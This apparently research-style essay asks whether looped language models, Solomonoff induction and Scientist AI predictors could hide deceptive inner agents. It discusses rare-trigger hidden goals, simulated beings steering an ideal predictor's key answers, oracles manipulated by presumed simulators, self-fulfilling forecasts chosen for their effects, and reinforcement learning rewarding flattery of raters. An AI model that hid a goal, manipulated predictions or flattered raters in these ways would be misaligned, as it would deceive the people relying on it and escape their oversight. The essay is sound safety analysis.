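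The claim about runtime can fail for looped models. Ouro's weights control its exit gate, so two settings of the weights can take different numbers of loops on the same token. If the loss penalizes loops, training can then favor the faster setting. Huginn is a less clear exception, because its loop count varies in training but is set at random, not by the weights. A looped model that always runs 32 loops fits Belrose's description completely. All three have a fixed number of stored parameters, although the full circuit grows with every loop.

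Belrose's point about the search still holds. Training a looped model still adjusts one set of weights in small steps and doesn't draw programs at random from a list, so we can't turn a count of possible goals into a probability. But the same reply also weakens a defence of predictors. If every candidate takes the same time to run, training can't favour the plain predictor for its speed, and extra reasoning is a disadvantage only to the extent that it takes away from prediction.

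### Situations that training never covers

Suppose a network contains an agent that behaves like a plain predictor until it reads a convincing argument that its developers' training method can't work. The developers have no such argument, or they would have used another method, so it never appears in the training data. The agent therefore makes the same predictions as a plain predictor on every training text. On this view, training does nothing to shape how the network behaves when it reads the argument, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

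Whether training removes a hidden goal depends heavily on how rare its trigger is. An agent that revealed itself on a random 1% of texts would have about a 0.004% chance of getting through a thousand texts unnoticed, and training would soon correct it. A trigger that came up on average once in a trillion tokens would have about a 45% chance of never appearing in Huginn's 800 billion training tokens. *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists several triggers that developers would struggle to rule out, including the solution to a famous factoring problem that nobody could compute during training, and running the system for a different length of time than in training. A looped model might be able to detect that it had passed its usual number of loops, even if the text looked ordinary.

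porby's expectation that a predictor's behaviour turns mostly to noise far outside its data applies here too. The one exception porby allows in the *FAQ* is a single deceptive agent that already drives the whole network. So the claim that training exerts no force on uncovered situations is correct about the loss, but it doesn't by itself explain why a coherent goal would be waiting there. The same weights handle familiar and unfamiliar texts, and what they do with the unfamiliar ones depends on what training built to handle the rest.

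porby would like researchers to try to produce this kind of agent in small models, to learn how it might develop, but isn't sure how they could do it without contriving the result.

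## Would an ideal predictor with unlimited compute be controlled by agents it simulates?

Nobody has shown that simulated agents would control an ideal predictor, but our best guarantee about such a predictor's errors doesn't rule it out. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015) presents it as a simple way to predict data superintelligently with unlimited computing power. It isn't trained by gradient descent, so it can't acquire a goal through an accident of training. If agents gain influence over its predictions, they do so by predicting well.

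### How Solomonoff induction predicts

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence using a machine that can run any program. If we chose programs for this machine by flipping coins, a few would print exactly the data seen so far and then continue. The method predicts from their continuations, weighting each program by the chance of flipping it. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* motivates this by assuming only that some randomly chosen program generated our world.

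Suppose the data so far are 010101. A 20-bit program prints alternating digits forever, and a 30-bit program alternates for six digits and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data, but the first has 1,024 times the weight, so together they give a probability of about 99.9% that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1 instead, the first program is ruled out and only the second determines later predictions.

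Nobody can run this procedure, because it involves infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will print again. The weights depend on the programming language, though switching languages changes a program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to encode a translator between the two languages.

### What the error bound guarantees

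Let μ be the true source of the data, meaning the rule that gives the real probability of each sequence, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the standard bound on how much worse Solomonoff induction does than somebody who knew μ all along:

total expected excess loss ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The proof takes two lines. The predictor's probability for a sequence x, written M(x), is a weighted sum over all possible sources, and μ is one of them, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The other terms can't be negative, so

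M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) ln 2

The left side of the second line is the predictor's total loss on x, and the first term on the right is the total loss of someone who knew the true probabilities. The first loss exceeds the second by at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence gets.

If the shortest program for the source is a million bits long, the total excess is at most about 693,000 nats. Over 10 trillion tokens, that averages less than one ten-millionth of a nat per token. The bound also covers predictions that people act on, because Solomonoff induction updates after every item. Next-token training has no comparable guarantee.

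But the bound doesn't restrict where the errors fall. A bound of 693,000 nats would allow about 100,000 predictions in which the predictor gave only a one-in-a-thousand chance to an outcome that was certain to occur. That is one token in 100 million, but those could be the tokens that mattered most. Hutter says that total bounds of this kind give no guarantee about the next prediction.

Hutter also shows that the errors can cluster at particular positions. If the data are an unbroken run of 1s, the predictor's probability for a 0 at position n is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n, because "print 1s until position n, then print a 0" is a short program when n is easy to describe. The predictor therefore assigns a higher probability to the sun not rising on day 2^20 than on a comparable day with no short description. Hutter calls such easily described positions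 "magic" instance numbers.

In that example, the mixture contains programs that fit the data for a long time and then depart from it, with no agents involved. Some departure points have short descriptions. According to the malign-prior argument, in some programs an agent could be choosing the departure point.

### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano set out the argument in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a fuller version with worked examples.

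The argument starts from the fact that Solomonoff induction favors shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. Suppose we want to predict what a particular woman will type next. One program could simulate her and her room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out her keyboard. The second would take far longer to run, but it might be shorter, because a universe's laws and starting conditions may have a shorter description than the state of a room. A third program could simulate a different universe, one whose inhabitants simulate ours.

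Xu uses a made-up programming language to explain how this detour can shorten a program. You have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks, and one command runs any quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write nearly any program is to use that command and write the rest in Python. Likewise, the shortest program for our data could produce it by simulating another inhabited universe.

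The next premise is that short programs can contain intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can produce elaborate patterns. A program for the game takes 6 bytes in one programming language. Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 starting pattern, which takes another 8 bytes, could eventually give rise to intelligent beings, though nobody has found a starting pattern of any size that does. Xu allows 2 more bytes to specify which cell to read as the program's output, for a total of about 16 bytes, and gives a full range of 10 to 1,000.

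These beings have had unlimited time to study physics. They may discover that their universe follows very simple laws and conclude that it must appear, with high weight, in the mixture of anyone using Solomonoff induction. They could then affect that person's predictions by changing what happens at their output cell. Xu makes the example less strange by putting us in their position. The mixture includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could change what that program predicts by moving iron.

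The beings would have a reason to use this influence if they cared about what happens in other universes. They could search for places where someone is using Solomonoff induction to make an important decision, work out what data that person has seen, and send those data through the output cell. Their program would then predict the data as well as one that nobody was manipulating. When the person needed a prediction to make the decision, the beings would send the answer that suited them.

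Xu argues that an honest program need not be shorter than a dishonest one, because the dishonest program doesn't need extra instructions for when to change course. It contains only the laws of a universe, and the beings who evolve there form the plan themselves.

A single manipulated answer would use very little of the error that the bound allows. Suppose honest programs hold 40% of the weight and give "yes" a probability of 90%, while the beings' program holds 60% and gives it 1%. The combined prediction is about 37%. If the answer turns out to be yes, the predictor has lost about 0.9 nats more than the honest programs did, and the bound allows 693,000. The beings' share of the weight falls from 60% to under 2%, but they may need only one answer. If the question was what would happen under some plan, and the answer persuades people to drop the plan, the prediction is never tested and the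 beings lose no weight for it.

### How many bits the agents could save

The argument requires the beings' program to have at least as much weight as the honest one. This isn't obvious, because the beings' program seems to need everything in the honest program plus a description of another universe. Christiano answers that the beings can work out some of the description themselves, without making their program longer.

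Let H be the number of bits the honest program needs to specify our laws of physics and the exact place where the data come from. The beings also have to specify our data, but they choose only among places where somebody is making an important decision with a version of Solomonoff induction that favours their universe. If such places are rare, ignoring all the others saves S bits. Specifying the beings' own universe and its output cell takes another A bits. Their program is therefore A + H − S bits long, which is shorter than the honest one if S is larger than A.

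Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together make S about 30 to 40 bits. Christiano thinks the beings' initial share of the mixture could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which puts A at about 20 or 30 bits, while Xu's 16 bytes would make it 128 bits.

| Bits for the agents' universe (A) | If they save 30 bits | If they save 40 bits |
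|---|---|---|
| 20 | Agents ahead, 1,000 to 1 | Agents ahead, 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 30 | Even | Agents ahead, 1,000 to 1 |
| 128 | Honest program ahead, 3 × 10^29 to 1 | Honest program ahead, 3 × 10^26 to 1 |

So the conclusion reverses within the range of guesses that the argument's proponents have offered. It also depends on how many civilisations would try. If only one in a thousand did, that would add another 10 bits to A.

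Xu considers the 128 bits (16 bytes) small because the facts that identify an important decision might take up a megabyte or more. If that whole megabyte counted as an advantage for the beings, they would win easily. But much of it is presumably ordinary information about our world, which they have to predict just as the honest program does. Only the part that follows from the decision's being important counts towards S, and nobody has worked out how large that part is.

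It is also unclear why the saving should require beings at all. A program could run through the same list of universes, pick out the places where people make important decisions, and predict from those, with nobody inside who might later alter the predictions. Christiano thinks this program would be longer, because writing out the whole mixture inside one of its own programs takes more bits than writing the laws of a simple universe. One critic replies that a civilisation has to build the same machinery out of its own physics and will have similar inefficiencies. I think both sides are relying mostly on intuition.

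### Could the agents steer something stronger than themselves?

The beings also have to know how to affect the output, which they can't see. Two programs can simulate the same universe and differ only in what they print, so the beings can't tell from inside which program is running them. If a machine has 80 output rules, and each could print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing, there are about 10^38 combinations. Guessing the right one carries a penalty of about 127 bits, more than any saving in the table.

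Christiano replies that the honest program has a similar problem. Almost none of the possible rules for reading data out of our universe would record one particular camera on Earth, and the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy to find. If beings deliberately built conspicuous signals in many places at once, those signals should match a larger share of the possible rules. The beings would get no feedback, but they could keep the signals running for billions of years.

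The LessWrong user nostalgebraist has a more basic objection. The beings live inside a program, so they can do only what programs can do, and no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. They therefore can't find out what someone using it would conclude by simulating that person's universe. At best they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would avoid programs that run for a very long time before producing any output, such as simulations of whole universes. On this account, the beings can influence Solomonoff induction, which nobody uses, but not the predictors people do use, even though they can understand those.

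Even with a suitable substitute, the beings would have to simulate a world containing a predictor that is simulating them. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, because it also has to simulate stars and planets that have nothing to do with the prediction. By the time their simulation reached the moment when somebody read their output, that moment would be far in their own past. They could try to forecast that moment instead, but they would be guessing about the distant future of another civilisation.

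A commenter answered that influencing something doesn't require a complete model of it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government trusts and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. The commenter also defended the idealisation, arguing that theorists often reason about a perfect version of a process and correct for the differences afterwards.

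nostalgebraist replied that some idealisations fail badly however small the correction looks. If you ignore the thin layer of slow air around a wing, you get the forces on the wing wrong, even though the layer is a tiny part of the air. A mixture containing beings who exactly understand the mixture might be a case of that sort. I find this the best of the objections, because the argument leans on the beings knowing a great deal about a calculation that they can't perform. It leaves room for beings who understand a weaker predictor well enough, and nobody has shown how large that gap in ability would need to be.

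### A predictor that thinks it is being simulated

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the list of programs. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, the government asks the oracle whether the president will approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity fights, and if it gives in. Ordinary evidence favours fighting.

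The oracle reasons that moments like this are very important and that a short simulation of an oracle answering a question takes little compute. Some civilisation may have run millions of these simulations, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. The most likely reason to run them is to influence real oracles that reason the same way. The oracle then concludes that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours, and expects them to show it a disappointed president if humanity fights. It therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better.

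The oracle in this story has no goal about the world. It could satisfy porby's definition of goal agnosticism and still hand planets to the aliens, because it predicts that somebody with goals controls what it will see next. Matolcsi's version also works without infinite compute, as long as the predictor reasons well about where its observations come from. The simulators in this version gain probability weight by running millions of simulations, whereas those in the original argument may run just one, in a place that takes very few bits to describe.

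Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities. Suppose the oracle is 99% sure that it is in a small simulation where one planet is at stake, and sees a 1% chance that it is in the real world, where a million planets are at stake. The real world then matters about 10,000 times as much to the decision. People who weighted each answer by what is at stake would mostly ignore the simulators. That rule is reasonable for the people making the decision, but next-token loss trains a model to give probabilities, so the rule would have to come from outside the predictor.

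*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly withdraws Cole Wyeth's earlier objection that the mixture weighs the evidence correctly, so if it takes simulators seriously, we should too, and it is odd to call that an attack. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Its prior allows for data from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust, so the true explanation needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. An explanation involving simulators interested only in decision-makers can leave out most of those bits, because that interest already narrows down the source. We already know that anything making predictions about our universe is somewhere inside it, so penalizing the true explanation for these extra bits is a mistake, and it gives the simulators an advantage.

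Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the predictor gets evidence that it isn't in that kind of simulation. This evidence builds up slowly, however, and a commenter suggested that simulators could stop each run soon after interfering and restart from the real, undisturbed history, so that their total weight wouldn't fall. Wyeth guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure the question matters outside theory.

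Others accept the argument but doubt its importance. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page edited by abramdemski, lists Charlie Steiner's post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Matolcsi also concedes that this probably doesn't matter in the real world in the medium term, because an honest oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

### Would a penalty on running time remove the agents?

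If the trouble comes from ignoring running time, the obvious fix is to count it. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's mixture gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing them. In one common form of speed prior, a program's weight is also divided by the number of steps it takes:

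weight = 2^(−ℓ) / t

Here ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, so doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit of length. Running for a trillion steps counts the same as adding about 40 bits.

This can change the result. Suppose the beings' universe has to run for 10^30 times as many steps as an honest simulation of ours, because it contains such a simulation along with everything else. The penalty would then add about 100 bits to the beings' total. They are never more than 20 bits ahead in the table above, so the honest program would now win in every case.

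But simulating our universe also takes a huge amount of compute, so a speed prior would favour fast approximations over either simulation. These might include a general-purpose predictor, written directly as a program and small enough to run quickly, which could have goals of its own. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises a similar problem for the hope that a speed penalty would eliminate deception. When a program has to handle many tasks, the penalty may favour fast learners that search for the simplest solution to each one. The preference for short programs would then return inside those learners.

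Speed priors have the same gap in their guarantee. If a deterministic program of length ℓ generates the data in t steps, the formula above gives a total loss of at most (ℓ + log₂ t) ln 2. For a million-bit program that runs for 10^30 steps, the time term adds only about 100 bits, and the bound still allows about 693,000 nats of loss, which could fall anywhere in the data. Cutting off every program after a fixed time gives a similar bound on loss relative to the programs that remain. In a discussion of that version, one LessWrong commenter pointed out that a predictor with goals could wait for the right moment to make a wrong prediction and still stay well within the bound.

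Speed priors also take a lot of compute to use. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that their variant can predict any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The variant is a more modest ideal than Solomonoff's, but it is still far beyond any machine because computing it can take doubly exponential time, where the exponent also grows exponentially.

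### porby's simulated universe

porby reached a related worry in some early notes on goal agnosticism. A predictor with enough compute might simulate a complete deceptive person, or a whole universe with such people in it, in the course of a single prediction. If the person's deceptive words were the best prediction, training would reward the predictor for containing somebody who produces them. porby conceded that this seemed to break goal agnosticism in the limit.

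porby then noticed a gap in the worry. Imagine a company treasurer who is honest at work but would steal if she believed nothing was real. A predictor that simulates her has learned from emails that she wrote in the real world, where she had no reason to think anyone was simulating her. If the simulated treasurer spots a flaw in her surroundings and starts stealing, her emails no longer match the real ones. Suppose the real treasurer refuses a corrupt offer 99% of the time and the simulated one only half the time. That adds about 0.64 nats to the expected loss each time such an offer comes up, an enormous error by the standards of training. So training should favour simulations in which she either doesn't notice or behaves as if she hadn't.

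I think this works for the people the predictor is meant to predict, as long as the training text covers their situation. porby expects that any capacity these people have for deception will appear only briefly during training, but is less confident of this where data are sparse. More compute should help, since a better simulation has fewer flaws for them to notice.

But the loss is the same for a treasurer who doesn't know that she is simulated and one who knows and waits, as with any hidden goal that leaves the predictions unchanged. porby's argument also has little bearing on Christiano's beings, who aren't characters in the text. We have no record of how they would behave outside a simulation, so their behaviour can't contradict one. They can know exactly what they are doing, and their output only has to match our data until they choose to deviate.

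### What carries over to a looped network

A finite looped network lacks most of what Christiano's argument relies on. Solomonoff induction includes every program from the start, so an agent needs only a short description to have some weight, whereas gradient descent has to build whatever a network contains. A looped model's internal state is also far too small for a civilisation to evolve in it, however many loops it runs, so the beings in the Game of Life aren't a realistic threat to a language model.

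Matolcsi's version applies more easily to a looped predictor, because it requires only skilled reasoning about simulators, which such a predictor might one day be capable of. But no simulator changed what came next in its training text, so using loops to consider that possibility would not make its predictions more accurate. The possibility would be more likely to matter if people asked the model to forecast the results of momentous decisions, the kind of question that made the oracle vulnerable.

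Like Solomonoff induction, a trained network can have low total error and still get one important prediction wrong, and the problem is worse if developers have frozen the network's weights. Solomonoff induction learns from every outcome, so in the earlier example the beings' share of the weight fell from 60% to under 2% after one false answer. A frozen network doesn't learn this way, so a process inside it that gave one false answer could give another the next time the same situation arose.

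A second predictor may also be more likely to emerge inside a real network. If a prediction method already made the best possible use of its compute, no process inside it could gain influence by predicting better with the same compute. Gradient descent on a looped network is far less efficient than that, and it could well find an internal procedure that learns from the text it is given much faster than training does. If that procedure had its own goal, it would run directly on the network's loops, without the slowdown of simulating a universe.

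## What must be true besides the loss for the argument to hold?

The objective-based argument relies on two conditions that the formula for next-token loss doesn't guarantee. The model's predictions must not affect the outcomes that training scores them against, and developers must keep training the model to predict instead of rewarding it for results. More compute makes both conditions harder to meet, because a predictor that computes for longer can work out what its answers would cause, and developers who pay for a thousand loops will probably want more than a slightly lower loss.

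### Forecasts that make themselves true

Researchers who study scoring rules usually take the first condition for granted, that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy made this an explicit assumption in 1956. But a forecast that a share price will fall can make people sell, which lowers the price. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about the worry that a machine built only to predict might learn to bring about what it predicts.

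Suppose a predictor announces a probability q that some event will happen, and people's reactions make the true probability 3q² − 2q³. The announcement is accurate only if q = 3q² − 2q³, which rearranges to q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) = 0. Only announcements of 0, 0.5 and 1 are therefore accurate after people react. These self-confirming announcements are called fixed points.

| Announced probability | Probability that results | Expected loss (nats) |
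|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Below 0.5 the losses mirror these, falling to zero at an announcement of 0. If developers select a predictor for its realised loss, meaning its loss after people have reacted, the best predictor announces 0 or 1, and the event then never happens or always happens. Announcing 0.5 would be just as honest but would score much worse. The selection therefore favours some outcomes over others, although nobody asked for them and the loss function is the usual one.

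A predictor trained on a fixed record gains nothing this way. If the event happened in 480 of 1,000 similar past cases, predicting a probability of 0.48 gives the lowest loss.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI announces the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's chosen formula for how readers react, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes a run exactly as likely as announced. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of about 0.33 nats under the logarithmic score. A forecast of about 97% makes a run about 94% likely and has a lower expected loss, 0.25, even though the bank would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

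The best-scoring forecast in that example is inaccurate, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using a different proper score. On average, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

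Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a class of rules that discourage manipulation on yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for such questions, some rules keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as you like if you know a limit on how strongly people react to forecasts. These rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and when there are several fixed points, they still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy. A language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, so developers can't rely on a scoring rule to remove the incentive to manipulate.

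### Fixed data within a run, feedback between runs

Oesterheld and colleagues' remedy is to hold the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. Ordinary next-token training does this automatically, because the text already exists. A problem arises when developers release a model, collect what happened next, and train again on the new data, because the model's forecasts may have influenced that data.

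In the first example, a predictor that starts by announcing 0.6 learns from the results that the event happens 64.8% of the time. After retraining it announces 0.648, and in the next rounds 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972. A predictor that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 in the same way. No round rewards the predictor for changing how likely the event is, but its announcements still move the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

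The bank example shows that fixed data remove the reward for steering but not the predictions' influence on events. Repeated retraining from a first announcement of 50% drifts to the honest answer of 10%, and from 65% it drifts to 90%. The starting point determines where the process ends, and it never settles on 97%, which is false but scores better. A series of such predictors could do a lot of harm by accident, but training would not teach them to choose their answers for their effects.

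Developers could also bring the reward back unintentionally. Suppose they train ten versions of a model on the same fixed text, release all ten, and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. Choosing this way rewards influence on the future, even though each version learned only from the past. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper forbids choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their accuracy after deployment.

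porby's reply to the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, in the *FAQ*, is that the context usually settles which prediction is right. This is convincing for most of what a language model does. If the text reads like a newspaper from 2019, the model should give the forecast that such a newspaper would have printed, and the old newspapers in its training data tell it what that was. It has no need to solve an equation for readers' reactions.

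The reply is weaker for the questions that would justify a thousand loops. Suppose a finance ministry asks a powerful predictor whether a bank will fail, and the prompt makes clear that the ministry will publish the answer. The training text doesn't show how people reacted to this predictor's announcements, and several different answers would each come true if published. A weak model would probably imitate an expert without identifying those answers, but a model with enough compute could find all of them, and the training loss wouldn't determine which one it gave.

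The freedom to choose among equally correct answers is not itself a goal, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a hidden agent could use it to influence events. The agent would not need to make a false prediction. It could announce a 90% chance of the bank run instead of 10%, cause the run by doing so, and still have an accurate record.

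### When training rewards results

Deployed frontier models don't meet the second condition. Developers first train them to predict the next token on a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then apply heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards the model based on the results of its outputs. The objective-based argument therefore covers at most the pretrained stage. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a model of the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it goal-directed.

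In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, an episode, and receives one reward R for it. Training then changes the weights in the direction

(R − average reward) × Σ ∇ log q(chosen token | text so far)

The sum has a term for every token in the answer, and each term is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely next time. If the answer did better than average, training makes all its tokens more likely, including the first, even though the success came 2,000 tokens later.

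Suppose 30% of human writers begin a maths solution by listing the known quantities, and a model gets the right answer 90% of the time when it begins this way and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Next-token loss is lowest if the model lists the quantities 30% of the time, which gives it an overall success rate of 62%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy is to list them every time, which raises the success rate to 90%. But a model that listed them even 99% of the time would have an expected next-token loss on that choice about 2.6 nats higher than one that matched the human rate.

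The model now produces an opening because of what the opening leads to, which is instrumental behaviour. Here it is harmless and useful, but the same arithmetic applies if the reward is a high rating from a person and the opening is flattery. Training would then favour flattery as a way to affect the rater, who is part of the outside world. This kind of prediction bias was supposed to be the sign of a goal, and reinforcement learning produces it by design.

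porby guesses that keeping some next-token training in the mix would not preserve the original property, and compares the added reward to a clever feature in a secure communications protocol that looks fine and inevitably gets exploited. porby prefers to get the same abilities by prediction alone. Developers can label each training record with how well it turned out, train the model to predict the records, and then ask it to continue a record labelled as a success. The simulated agent in that record has a goal, but training never rewards the model for reaching it.

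This method still depends on the first condition. If the model writes its own training records and the label measures how well it predicted them, it could end up repeating one nonsense phrase forever, because it predicts that phrase perfectly. Such a model would be useless, but porby thinks it would technically still be goal-agnostic, since it does nothing to protect or extend its success. Training only on fixed data from elsewhere avoids this feedback, but porby accepts that it makes a model less capable.

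### Reinforcement learning on the loops

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for predicting real text rather than for results. *Emergent Reasoning via Recursive Latent Reinforcement Pretraining*, a 2026 conference paper by Subbaraj, Abbes and colleagues, applies it this way to hidden computation. The method adds a small module that refines a language model's internal state several times for every token and makes a prediction after each step. Training scores all these predictions with next-token loss. On texts that involve reasoning, it also rewards the model for the probability it gives to the true next token.

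The true next token comes from existing text, so the model still isn't rewarded for making later tokens easier to predict. But if the reward is the probability the model gave that token, rather than its logarithm, it encourages exaggeration, like the improper rule for the weather forecaster. If the true chance is 60% and the reward and the ordinary loss have equal weight, the best prediction would be about 65%. This bias doesn't favor any outcome in the world, and it nearly disappears when the text has only one plausible continuation.

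The result would be different if a looped model wrote its own answers and training rewarded it for whole episodes. The update for each token would run back through the loops that led to it. A loop that computed which token would lead to a convenient future could then raise the score, and training would strengthen it.

A looped model could also do more of this planning before it writes anything that people can read, so neither the compute-based argument nor the objective-based one would give much protection. How much planning would move into the loops depends on how many loops the training updates reach back through and whether written reasoning works better than reasoning in the loops.

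Developers have a reason to start rewarding results as compute grows. As the halting-cost example showed, next-token loss gives little incentive to run a thousand loops on a difficult problem, but a reward for correct answers gives a strong one. Subbaraj and colleagues already allow their reward to be restricted to the part of the text that contains the answer. Their reward is still predictive, but the same wish to improve answers could lead other developers to reward results.

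### How Scientist AI tries to secure both conditions

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design for a predictor that would stay free of goals as its compute increased. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the data and gives more weight to simple theories that fit well. A neural network then answers questions by averaging what the theories imply according to their weights, much as Solomonoff induction does with programs.

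For any consistent question, the data and the prior weights determine a single correct answer, called the Bayesian posterior. A network with limited compute can only approximate it. More compute brings the network closer, so Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer and more accurate as compute grows. They contrast this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, where more compute helps the agent find unintended ways to score well.

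The design meets the first condition by training on a fixed dataset, and the second by giving no reward for an answer's effects. It also keeps no memory between questions. A network could use recurrence to process a long question and still fit the design, as long as its internal state was reset before the next one.

Self-fulfilling predictions need extra treatment, and the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. For the bank, this gives the probability of a run with no announcement, which the predictor's answer can't affect. But that probability may be wrong once the newspaper prints it. The method can also fail if the imagined situation contradicts the data outright, because the conditional probability is then undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

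Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper treats each announcement as an intervention. The predictor separately estimates how likely a bank run would be if we published 10%, if we published 90%, and so on for every possible announcement. Each estimate has one correct value. Ordinary code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for announcements that would be accurate once published. If it finds several, it chooses among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish 10% in the bank example.

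*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory (2026)* observes that the problem of multiple answers has moved from the predictor to the scaffold. That seems to me an improvement. Somebody still has to favour an outcome, but the preference is in a rule that people can read rather than in the network's weights.

The scaffold also has a guardrail that withholds any answer the predictor expects to make a specified harm much more likely, but many small increases could still add up. If each of 500 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 150-fold. The argument in the 2026 paper therefore needs a separate assumption that the whole series of approved answers is safe. Consistent with this limitation, *AI Safety* (2026) describes the predictor as complementary to checks on the complete system. A user could also turn the predictor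 into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

### Objections to the safety argument

More compute can make the predictor no safer than the posterior it approximates. The 2025 paper gives two reasons to expect that the posterior won't favour theories with hidden agendas, though it says the threat needs more research. One is that an agenda makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior weight. The other is that the network never has enough compute, so using any of it on an agenda makes its predictions worse elsewhere.

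The second reason depends on compute and weakens as compute grows, which fits poorly with the claim that the system gets safer with more compute. The first reason doesn't depend on compute, but it assumes that the agenda needs extra bits. According to the malign-prior argument, it doesn't need them, because the agents evolve inside a short program and form their plans themselves. The 2026 paper doesn't settle the disagreement, because it assumes that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

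For predictors that are still short of the ideal, the 2026 paper relies on the bound

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we group randomly initialised networks, before any training, by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

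The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that the two numbers, C and R, are small. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either one directly. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects, and so doesn't directly push it toward dangerous ones, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes.

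In one example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, which makes 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

The paper says that its figure is only illustrative and that its theorem doesn't assume independence. But an inner agent is worrying because its mistakes would not be independent. A single mechanism that recognised dangerous replies and approved them would make all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a million had such a mechanism, about one in a million would cause the harm, however many mistakes it required.

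The argument also resembles the counting argument for scheming, but its conclusion is the opposite, that danger is unlikely because there are many harmless ways to be wrong. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting applies here too. Training might favour general-purpose search because search improves predictions, and search might be more common among dangerous predictors than among harmless ones. C could then be large even though no reward depended on harm.

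Bengio and colleagues try to define precisely when training is indifferent to outcomes. If two sets of futures are equally likely given the past, the training process must treat a predictor and its counterpart with those futures swapped alike. In their example, published predictions influence a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A predictor that satisfies this symmetry can't pull the number towards 10 from both sides, because its mirror image would pull towards −10. But it can pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out many arbitrary targets but not all of them, and they note that the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behaviour alone.

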